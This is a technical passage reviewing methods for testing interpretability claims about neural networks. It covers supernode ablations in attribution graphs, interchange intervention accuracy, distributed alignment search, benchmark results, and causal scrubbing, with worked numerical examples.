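In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of each supernode in their 18-layer research model and measured the effect on the others. As the grouped graph predicts, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for saying its initial letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced "say DA\_", which needs a letter from each word, as predicted. The effect on "say DA\_" is better evidence than the effect on "say D\_", because the link from a word to its initial is direct and the method guarantees direct effects. The word groups also have direct edges to the output, so a fall in the probability of "DAG" is partly guaranteed too.

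Flipping "say \_A" or "say DA\_" at the usual strength, a factor of −1, barely changed the output. Ameisen and colleagues explain that "say \_A" contains one feature, while "say D\_" contains six, and that "say \_A" acts on the output indirectly. When they multiplied the activation of "say \_A" by −5 instead, the output did change. A factor of −5 changes the activation by six times its original size, so this result shows that the group can influence the output under a very large change, but not that its ordinary activation had much effect on this prompt.

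They describe their choice of steering strength as somewhat ad hoc. Setting features to zero often didn't change the model's answer meaningfully, so they used negative multiples. When they added features from another prompt, they often needed activations well above the usual level. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, which could happen if, for example, features outside the group had the same effect. But a group that simply matters less than the diagram suggests would also need strong steering, so finding a strength that works doesn't show which explanation is right.

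The choice of layers creates a similar problem. For each acronym supernode, the range of layers was chosen because it suppressed the output most. The largest of several results tends to overstate the typical effect, even if every measurement is accurate. A researcher could avoid this by fixing the range in advance or reporting results for every range. Another option is to run the same search on a comparison group with equal influence, much as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) matches influence when it swaps one entity for another.

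The other case is factual recall. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. The grouped graph has two main paths. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, while "Michael Jordan" activates features related to basketball, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues take this to confirm that the two paths run in parallel.

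A language model of this kind only passes information forward through the text, so features on the later word "sport" can't affect features on "Jordan". Information could have flowed from "Jordan" to "sport", so the only informative part of that result is that suppressing "Michael Jordan" left "sport" mostly intact.

The "Michael Jordan" group also shows that grouped features can have little in common. It includes features that respond to "Michael", an early feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to several unrelated things. One of them is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues included it because it was relevant on this prompt, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain this one answer. The joint test supports the claim that these features collectively matter for "basketball", but it gives no reason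 to expect them to act together on another prompt.

### Does influence in the graph predict the effect of ablation?

Case studies can't show how often a graph's predictions are right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared influence in the graph with the effects of ablation on 20 prompts. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of all lengths is

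B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, A gives the direct effects, A² gives the effects through one intermediate node, and so on. They ablated every feature in turn, using constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and measured the change in each later feature relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. This measures whether two lists are in the same order, with 1 for perfect agreement. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than its activation.

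A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others, but it is a limited test of merged groups. It measures single features, so it doesn't include merging error. It compares ranks, so a graph could overestimate every large effect by a factor of three and still score well. Both quantities are unsigned, so mistaking a large decrease for a large increase doesn't lower the correlation. Ameisen and colleagues note that features often influence each other through several paths, sometimes with different signs. If one path contributes +0.3 and another −0.3, the influence score is 0.6, but the paths cancel and the real effect is zero.

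The same comparison would work for groups. Researchers could add up the signed effects that the graph predicts for all members of a group, ablate those members together, and compare the predicted and measured effects by size as well as by rank.

In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the network and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. They changed an earlier feature, added the direction that a feature responds to, or added a random direction. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the error is divided by the squared size of the network's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the mismatch at this layer is in the direction of the change, not its size. In later layers, errors in size can become extreme, especially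 with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the replacement model keeps the network's normalization factors fixed.

The later effects that could reveal a bad merge are also the ones that the replacement model predicts worst. If changing "Digital" affects the output differently than the merged graph predicts, the error may therefore come from the replacement model rather than the grouping. Running the same joint intervention in the unmerged replacement model helps to show which is responsible.

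Mazur and colleagues leave more of the original model free to respond. They use a transcoder only for the MLP that contains the changed feature and run everything else as usual, including 41 later blocks of layers that their graphs don't cover. They judge the effect on the finished image. Since they don't hold attention fixed, the set-up no longer guarantees the direct effects. A "feature" in these case studies is often a supernode of two to six features that are active on the same tokens, so many of the tests change several features at once.

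For ten of the experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention. They didn't know which was which and chose from labels fixed in advance. One experiment tried to overcome a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. At a matched budget, features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. Comparing the graph's choice of features with plausible alternatives gives a stronger result than showing that a group has some effect. The search for case studies was exploratory and covered about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, but Mazur and colleagues kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked.

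### AND, OR and members that do nothing

Even a perfect joint result leaves open what the individual members do. Suppose a later feature becomes active when 3a + b exceeds some threshold. Depending on the threshold, the same two members can have three different relations to it:

| Threshold | Both on | Only a on | Only b on | Both off | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | active | active | active | inactive | a OR b |
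| 2.5 | active | active | inactive | inactive | a decides, b is irrelevant |
| 3.5 | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | a AND b |

A joint ablation compares "both on" with "both off". Those two columns are the same in every row, so a researcher can't use the test to tell whether either member alone is enough, both are necessary, or b is irrelevant. The joint test would still succeed if the researcher added any number of irrelevant features to a group that works.

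Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such relations in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model's main task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They classified each component's incoming connections as AND gates, OR gates or ADDER gates, in which the inputs add up. To check the classification, they removed one or two connections at random, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the model's output changed. In AND gates, removing one connection changed the output about as much as removing two. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two changed the output much more than removing one.

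They also found that OR gates almost exclusively combine components with the same function, while AND gates typically combine different functions. Their components were attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features, but the finding is relevant to supernodes because people usually group features that seem to do the same thing. If that pattern carries over, many supernodes will contain features that back each other up, so the group will matter a great deal even though no single member does.

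Removing one feature can also cause another in the group to become more active and make up for the loss. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive parts of the network could dampen the effect of an ablation in this way. A joint intervention prevents compensation within the group because it sets every member at once.

### Removing and restoring members

The natural remedy is to remove one member at a time. For the merged graph to make a prediction, the researcher has to hold the other members at their original values, since otherwise the group's total isn't fixed. If the summary is the total activation and removing the whole group changes the output by E, then removing member i should change it by

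E × (activation of i) / (total activation of the group).

In the running example with both members on, E is 4, so the merged graph predicts a loss of 2 from removing either one. The actual losses are 3 and 1, so each prediction is off by 1, a quarter of the group's total effect, even though the joint test found no error. Repeating the individual removals while letting the remaining members respond would also measure compensation.

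Removing any single member of an OR group has no effect, so one could wrongly conclude from leave-one-out tests that none of the members matters. Chen and colleagues show how to fix this by intervening in two directions, which they call noising and denoising. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces some components' activations with ones from an altered input. Denoising starts from the altered input and restores some of the original activations. They prove that noising finds complete AND gates but can miss parts of OR gates, and that the reverse is true of denoising. Both find ADDER gates.

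For a supernode, this means removing each member from the intact group, then restoring each member alone while the rest of the group is switched off. In an AND group, removing any member destroys the whole effect, and restoring any one alone brings nothing back. In an OR group, removing any one member loses nothing, and restoring any one alone brings back the whole effect. If the effects add up, removing a member loses as much as restoring it alone brings back, as with the 3 and 1 in the running example. Chen and colleagues found that they could mistake ADDER connections for AND or OR connections if their noising and denoising circuits differed much in size, so they matched the number of connections in the two circuits.

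Another check is to take two members of a group and subtract the effects of removing each one alone from the effect of removing both. The result is zero if the effects add up, positive if the members act like an OR, and negative if they act like an AND. In the running example it is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so a and b don't interact. Merging them can still be harmful, because the plain sum weights them equally even though their effects are very different. A group summarized by its total activation therefore has to pass both checks.

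Removing and restoring each member of a group of n takes 2n runs, which is manageable even for large groups, but some relations involve more than one or two members. If a later feature needs any two of three members, removing one has no effect, and neither does restoring one. Only tests on larger subsets can reveal the rule. The "say D\_" group has six features, so all 64 subsets can be tested. A group of 40 has about 1.1 trillion subsets, and Chen and colleagues reject exhaustive testing for this reason. The practical alternative is to sample subsets, predict each effect from the remaining activation, and report the average error and the worst error found. Ordinary text never produces many of the combinations that random sampling would pick, so it makes sense to start with subsets whose members are active together on other prompts.

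## Does moving a group's state from one input to another give the predicted answer?

An interchange intervention puts a group into a state that the network reaches on some other input. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and records the value of every member of the group, then runs the network on a second input, called the base, while holding the members at the recorded values. To predict the output, the researcher calculates the merged node's summary value on the source and inserts it into the merged graph's run on the base. If the network's output matches the prediction, the merged node has passed one test.

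A swap usually changes the proportions between the group's members, so it can reveal merging errors that scaling the whole group hides. Each new value is also one that the network produces on the source input, but the source's state for the group and the base input's state for everything else may form a combination that no ordinary input produces.

Researchers usually build supernodes from features that are active on one prompt, so the "Texas" features will probably be inactive on a prompt about California. Copying their activations from that prompt into the Dallas prompt would then only ablate "Texas", without putting "California" in its place. To test whether a group represents "the state in question", the researcher would have to include the California features too.

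### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; G ← G(s)) = H(b; S ← S(s)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in D, and

- D is the list of pairs the researcher tests, and |D| is the number of pairs;
- b is the base input and s is the source input;
- N is the network, G is the group, and G(s) is the joint state of its members on the source;
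- H is the merged graph, S is its merged node, and S(s) is that node's summary value on the source;
- the arrow means "set to", so N(b; G ← G(s)) is the network's output on the base after the swap;
- 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not.

For a language model, the output is usually the most likely next token. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the merged graph give the same answer.

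IIA is a graded version of the exact condition τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)), which has to hold for every intervention. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a score for how similar the two sides are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the scores into one number. IIA scores a matching output as 1 and anything else as 0, and takes the average. An IIA of 90% therefore means that the final outputs match for 90% of the sampled swaps. It doesn't measure how wrong the other 10% are, or whether the merged graph was right about the nodes in between. Taking the largest error instead of the average gives a worst-case measure.

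In a very small network, a researcher can test every swap. One example network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. Moving two groups at once, each from its own source, raises the number of combinations to 531,441. Geiger and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that all of these swaps give the predicted answer. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test every swap, so IIA is always an estimate from a sample, and the choice of sample affects the result.

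### One swap, step by step

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates a swap with two-digit addition. The simpler model adds the ones digits, works out whether to carry a one, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The hypothesis is that a small group of features in the language model stores the carry.

1. The base input is "17+25=". The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the normal answer is 42.
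2. The source input is "30+47=". The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. The researcher runs the language model on the source and records the two features in the group. They are part of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, at the token for the second number.
4. The researcher runs the language model on the base with the two features held at their recorded values.
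5. The simpler model makes the same change. It keeps the digits of 17 and 25 but sets the carry to 0, so the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the ones digit is still 2, and the predicted answer is 32.
6. In the illustration, the language model also outputs 32, so this swap counts as a match.

The predicted answer, 32, is wrong for both sums, so the match is informative. The output would still be 42 if the two features had no effect, and 77 if they held everything about the source. Only a group that holds the carry and little else should give 32. One match could still be luck, and on this task real models matched the predictions much less reliably than the illustration suggests.

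### Scoring the running example

In the running example, the output is y = 3a + b and the merged graph predicts 2S, where S = a + b. Suppose again that (0,0) and (1,1) each occur 45% of the time and the mixed states, (1,0) and (0,1), 5% each. Only a and b affect y, so when both are replaced with their values from the source, the base has no effect on the output. The prediction is right only when the source has a = b, which happens 90% of the time, so moving both members together gives an IIA of 90%.

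Now suppose a comes from one source and b from another. Each equals 1 half the time, and the two are now independent, so all four settings are equally likely. The merged graph is still right only when the two values agree, so the IIA drops to 50%.

Both tests use the same network, merged graph and inputs. The first measures how well the merged node predicts the effect of group states at the rates at which they occur. The second breaks up the correlation between the group's members, so the mixed states, where the merged graph fails, occur five times as often. An IIA is hard to interpret unless the researcher says how they chose the pairs and whether they moved the group's members together.

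The choice of output matters too. Suppose that a researcher only checks whether y is above some threshold, much as one might check only a language model's top token:

| Output compared | Both members from one source | Each member from its own source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of y | 90% | 50% |
| Whether y is above 2.5 | 95% | 75% |
| Whether y is above 3.5 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 2.5, the merged graph is wrong only for (1,0). With a threshold of 3.5, both y and the prediction are below the threshold in the mixed states, so every answer matches. That is fair if we only want to know whether y exceeds 3.5, but it is little evidence that the merged graph predicts y itself. Similarly, a merged graph of a language model can get the logits badly wrong and still have a high IIA if the top token stays the same.

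### From whole neurons to learned directions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, used swaps to test simple models of logical reasoning against language networks, but scored the results differently. They built a graph of 1,000 examples, linking two examples if swapping in both directions gave the predicted answers. Their score was the size of the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The simple model never fails on swaps within this set, but a single failed swap between two examples keeps them from both being in it. IIA, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead measures how often swaps give the predicted answer.

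These early tests assumed that each variable in the simple model corresponded to its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail in a network with two hidden units. The network outputs "true" only if both its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

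h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ stood for the first input, copying it from the source should turn the answer to "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the total is only 1.54 and the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Copying the first of these produces a total of 1.88, and the answer is "true", as predicted.

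Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they introduced, learns such a rotation. It multiplies the hidden vector by a rotation matrix, replaces a chosen number of the new coordinates with their values from the source, rotates the vector back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, so that the output matches the simpler model's prediction more often. On a version of the shape-matching task, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a trained network with 16 units per layer. The nearest grouping of whole neurons reached 73%, and the best grouping found by brute-force search reached 60%. These figures are the best of three runs and were scored on the training data, so they are somewhat optimistic.

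A perfect IIA still doesn't mean that a group holds only the variable it is named after. In another experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions in BERT, an older language model from Google, that seemed to store whether the first word implied the second, with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation then split those directions almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. So the model was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. On the shape task, by contrast, they couldn't split the directions for "these two match" into the identities of the objects. A merged group can therefore pass every swap while its members hold quite different information, and a label based on the IIA alone could be wrong about what the group stores.

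### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS, single neurons, and sparse autoencoder features as ways to find the part of a hidden vector that plays the role of a given variable. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary similar to a transcoder, but it reproduces its own input rather than an MLP's output. They chose the neurons or features by training a mask to maximize agreement with the simpler model. As a baseline, they copied the whole vector.

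The table gives the IIA, in percent, at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

| Variable | DAS | Chosen neurons | Chosen dictionary features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in a multiple-choice question | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Position of the answer among the choices | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Language of a city | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
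| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65 | 58 | 55 | 45 |

DAS is unsurprisingly best or tied for best throughout, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the simpler model's predictions. The dictionary features never do better than plain neurons here. Their column is the most relevant to supernodes, because a supernode is also a list of dictionary features. A supernode chosen by its label lacks the advantage of a mask trained on IIA, but it can include features from several layers.

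Choosing the best layer makes the results look better. Copying the whole vector gives the right answer letter every time at the best layer, but 77% of the time on average over the layers tested. For the city's continent, DAS scores 83% at the best layer and 75% on average. Mueller and colleagues also removed every pair in which the model got the base or the source wrong, so these scores don't cover the model's mistakes.

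On the carry, even DAS reached only 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma-2-2B, which the paper describes as chance level. It suggests that the models may not use a carry, or may store it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. Llama treats a multi-digit number as one token while Gemma splits it up, which probably explains some of the difference between their scores. A low IIA can therefore mean that the simpler model is wrong, or that the researcher looked in the wrong place.

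*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on new methods that researchers submitted to the same benchmark later in 2025. One team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. In Llama, the simpler of the team's two versions raised the best score from 64% to 79% for a city's country, from 70% to 79% for its language, and from 83% to 89% for its continent. It did not change the best score for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that more flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for further controls.

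### Swaps that the wrong group would pass

A high IIA is weak evidence if most of the predictions are easy to get right. Suppose a researcher studying the running example copies the wrong components, which have no effect on y, so the output stays at the base's value. If the base and the source are independent draws from the same distribution as before, the output still matches the merged graph's prediction 40.5% of the time, because the two inputs are often both (0,0) or both (1,1). If the researcher uses only pairs with different values of S, the wrong components score 0% and the right ones 85%. This is slightly lower than the right components' original 90%, but the difference between the right and wrong components is much clearer.

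Mueller and colleagues balance their pairs for this reason. Half of their addition pairs are random, and about half of those predict a change in the answer. The remaining pairs all predict a change. For example, with base 17+75 and source 11+71, the answer should change from 92 to 82. A swap with no effect would therefore score about 25%, so Llama's 65% on the carry is a real but partial success. For the cities, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, and half ask about another attribute, which should stay the same. Copying the whole vector tends to change every attribute, so it fails on many of the prompts where the answer should stay the same.

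Competing hypotheses also have to predict different answers for the pairs. Suppose the base question's choices are labeled A, B, C and D, and the correct answer to the source question is its second choice. If the source's choices are also labeled A, B, C and D, in that order, copying the answer's position and copying its letter both predict "B". If they are labeled W, X, Y and Z, copying the position still predicts "B", but copying the letter predicts "X", so only this kind of pair can show whether the group holds the position or the letter.

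This problem affects every kind of group, including a fixed list of features. A simple remedy is to report the IIA separately for swaps that should change the output and swaps that shouldn't, alongside the scores for a random group of the same size and for the whole vector.

### Directions that activate unused pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that a learned direction can produce the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, u and d. u is 1 for prompts about Texas and 0 for other prompts, but later layers don't use it. Changing d would change the output, but d is 0 on every input. Neither coordinate explains how the network uses the fact that a prompt is about Texas.

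We can also swap the vector's position along the diagonal, the direction halfway between u and d. The base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Their positions along the diagonal are 0 and 0.71, so the swap moves the base to (0.5, 0.5). Since d is now 0.5, the output changes, and this happens exactly when the source is about Texas. A search for directions with a high IIA would favor this one, although the network never sends information about Texas through d.

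*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists a reply by Wu and colleagues among the counterarguments to recent criticism of causal abstraction. A direction isn't suspect just because it mixes several coordinates. In the two-unit network above, the rotated direction gave the right answer, while the single neuron gave the wrong one. Real networks may also store a variable along a direction that later layers only partly use, so an unused component doesn't make the whole direction an illusion. One useful check is to measure how much the part of the direction that affects the output varies across ordinary inputs. In the example with u and d, that part doesn't vary at all.

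Copying whole components from a fixed list can't cause this problem, because each component takes the value it has on the source. Copying u gives (1, 0), copying d gives (0, 0), and copying both gives (1, 0). In all three cases, d stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Dictionary features are also learned directions, but they are trained to reproduce the network's activations, not to change its answers in swaps.

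Swapping a fixed list of components can still activate an unused pathway if the list leaves something out. Suppose a and b are equal on every input, and a later component becomes active only when they differ. If the group contains a but not b, copying a from another input can activate that later component, which no ordinary input does. This is a reason to check which parts of the network become active after a swap, even if the answer matches the prediction.

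### Maps that fit any network

DAS allows only rotations, so it may miss information that a network stores in more complicated ways. But allowing any reversible map between the hidden vector and the new coordinates makes the test empty, because some map will align almost any network with any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, proves this mainly from two conditions: each layer's hidden state determines the input, and, for every possible answer, some hidden state in each layer produces it. Under the first condition, a flexible enough map can recover the input and calculate any variable from it, so the map carries out the algorithm's steps instead of the network. Under the second, the map can always make a swap end in a state that gives the required answer.

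The experiments compared using no map, a rotation, and a reversible neural network. On the same shape-matching task, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, which seems to show where the network does the computation. But with the neural-network map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. That map gave an IIA above 80% even in a network with random weights.

They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. Their largest model, with 410 million parameters, only begins to learn this task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map reached almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability and was close to perfect only at the end of training. A rotation's IIA therefore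 seems to depend partly on what the network has learned, while the flexible map's IIA hardly did.

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. On the shape task, even the neural-network map stayed around 50% for an algorithm that stores only the first object, and Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small. The map constructed in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so scores on new inputs are more informative than scores on the training pairs. But scores on new inputs aren't enough on their own, because the maps for random networks also did well on held-out pairs.

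Restricting the map to rotations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the shape task. In small networks it couldn't raise the IIA above chance, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. Judging by the larger networks, though, it can exploit random structure when there is enough of it. Anyone who reports a learned alignment should therefore run the same search on a network with random weights.

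None of this applies to a group with a fixed list of members and a fixed summary, such as their total activation, because there is no map to adjust. It can apply in a weaker form if researchers try many lists and keep the one with the highest IIA. The masks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark automate this search. They can't create new directions, but with thousands of features to choose from, they can still fit quirks of the training pairs, so the final score should come from inputs not used in the selection.

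### Using different simple models for different inputs

An IIA of 70% could mean that the simpler model is right about how the network handles most inputs, or that it is wrong about how the network works but often gives the right answer anyway. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, address this by using different simple models for different inputs.

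They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs). For each layer, they tested whether the network still held the numbers separately, had added two of them, or had the total. Through layer 4, swapping the individual numbers worked well. By layer 11, the network held only the total. In the layers between, no informative model was fully accurate, but the one that adds the first two numbers first did better than those that start with a different pair. This makes sense because GPT-2 can't use the third number while it is processing the second.

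To combine models, Pîslar and colleagues test swaps between every pair of inputs under each simple model. They then assign as many inputs as they can to one of the models, while keeping its average IIA on those inputs above a chosen threshold, and repeat the process with the inputs that remain. Any input that fits none of them goes to a trivial model, which specifies the answer but not how the network computes it. The trivial model is always right and explains nothing, so they report both the IIA and the share of inputs that a non-trivial model covers.

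They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, single models covered at most half of the inputs in layer 10, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they lowered the required IIA to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them no longer helped. On the addition task, combining models also helped only when the required IIA was high.

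One weakness is that the method selects inputs *because* their swaps succeed. It produces a list of inputs, and there may be no rule for determining in advance which model applies. Both tasks are small enough to test every input, but making predictions about new prompts for a language model would require such a rule.

For a supernode, the equivalent would be to use the merged node on some prompts and keep the members separate on others. In the running example, the merged node would cover the 90% of inputs on which a and b agree. Moving both members together between those inputs gives an IIA of 100%. But if a comes from an input with (1,1) and b from one with (0,0), the group is in state (1,0), and the prediction is wrong again. The IIA is still 50% when the members are taken from separate inputs, even though the merged graph is correct on every input it covers.

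## Can states that the merged node treats as equal be exchanged?

A merge is exact only if group states with the same summary value have the same effect. The most direct test is to find two inputs that give the group the same summary value but different member values, copy the member values from one input into the run on the other, and check whether the output changes. In the running example, where y = 3a + b and S = a + b, replacing (a, b) = (1, 0) with (0, 1) leaves S at 1 but changes y from 3 to 1.

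This test needs only the list of members and the summary. The merged graph must make the same prediction for both states, so the researcher doesn't have to know what that prediction is. The test therefore separates errors in the merge from errors in the arrows around it, but it can't check the arrows. A merged graph that predicted −2S instead of 2S would score the same. Swaps between inputs with different summary values, scored by IIA, would reveal that mistake.

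Exchanges also put a number on the merging error. If only the group affects y, and each replacement is a random draw from the inputs with the same S, then

average of (change in y)² = 2 × (average variance of y among inputs with the same S).

That variance is the smallest mean squared error that any rule for predicting y from S can achieve, so half the average squared change equals this minimum. Suppose again that (0,0) and (1,1) each occur 45% of the time and the mixed states 5% each. S is 1 for 10% of inputs. For those inputs, the replacement is the other mixed state half the time, which changes y by 2. The average squared change is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, and the minimum error is 0.1, which is achieved by predicting 2S.

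In a real network, two prompts almost never give a group exactly the same total activation. One option is to accept totals within, say, 5% of each other, although part of any change in the output may then come from the difference in totals. Another is to rescale the imported state. If a group has activations (2, 5, 1) on the prompt under study and (4, 0, 1) on another, multiplying the second set by 8/5 gives (6.4, 0, 1.6), so both sets add up to 8. This tests the other prompt's proportions at the original strength, but the rescaled state may never occur naturally.

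### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a non-profit that works on AI safety, extends such exchanges to a hypothesis about a whole network. The longer write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, defines a hypothesis as h = (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computation, drawn as a graph.
- I is a simpler graph whose nodes compute readable properties of the input.
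- c matches each node of I to a different node of G, and G must have every edge that I has.

The hypothesis treats any part of G without a match in I as irrelevant. Researchers may redraw G as long as it computes the same outputs, so they can combine a supernode's members into one node and let the matching node in I hold their total activation. The hypothesis then permits exchanges between any inputs with the same total.

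In one example, the input is three numbers. Node A supposedly checks whether the first number is above 3, and B does the same for the second number. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other.

The algorithm makes as many such exchanges as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a random reference input, which determines the correct answer.
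2. For each relevant node that feeds the output, pick a random input on which the matching node in I has the same value as on the reference.
3. Move back to the inputs of that node and repeat, now matching values on the newly picked input.
4. Give irrelevant nodes their activations on a random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and average the results over many reference inputs.

If f measures the behaviour, usually as a loss, and D is the dataset, a correct hypothesis should give

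E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Causal scrubbing gives each route through the network its own mixture of inputs, so one component can have different values on different routes. Geiger and colleagues' interventions instead give a component one value, which everything downstream receives. The difference matters if the running example has a second output, z = a + 3b, and the researcher observes only y + z. Exchanging (1,0) for (0,1) leaves y + z at 4. But causal scrubbing can use (1,0) to compute y and (0,1) to compute z, which gives 3 + 3 = 6. It therefore rejects the claim that y and z each depend only on S, although an ordinary exchange shows no error. The drawback is that the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

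### Recovered loss

Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage:

recovered loss = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original on average, and 0% means it does no better than the baseline. Scores can fall outside this range.

Suppose the correct answer in the running example is always 3a + b, and the loss is the squared error. The original loss is 0. Replacing the group's state with one from a random input gives a baseline loss of 7.4, while exchanging only states with the same S gives 0.2. The recovered loss is 1 − 0.2/7.4, or about 97%. If all four states are equally common, the baseline loss is 5, the loss from same-S exchanges is 1, and the recovered loss falls to 80%.

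The 97% is misleadingly high because 90% of the inputs have S = 0 or S = 2, where a state can only be exchanged for itself. On the inputs with S = 1, the recovered loss is only 57%. For a supernode, it would help to report how often an exchange changed the members' values and how much the output changed when it did. Here, only 5% of the exchanges change the state, but each of those changes y by 2.

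### Testing an explanation of induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text has already mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests how two such heads work in a small model with two attention layers.

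An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and then copies information called a value. In the standard explanation, the queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves. The keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so the key for "ley" carries the information that "Durs" came before it.

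The experiments used text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text. The scores below give the percentage of this 0.053 difference that each hypothesis recovered, first for queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
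|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add input from all first-layer heads, but with attention patterns from other text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Return to 2, but for queries treat three heads as always attending to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
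| 5. Add two classes of token for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The standard explanation misses most of what these heads use. Hypothesis 3 recovers the most because it leaves four heads alone and explains little about them, so it isn't necessarily the best explanation. Hypothesis 4 recovers five points less but gives a more specific account.

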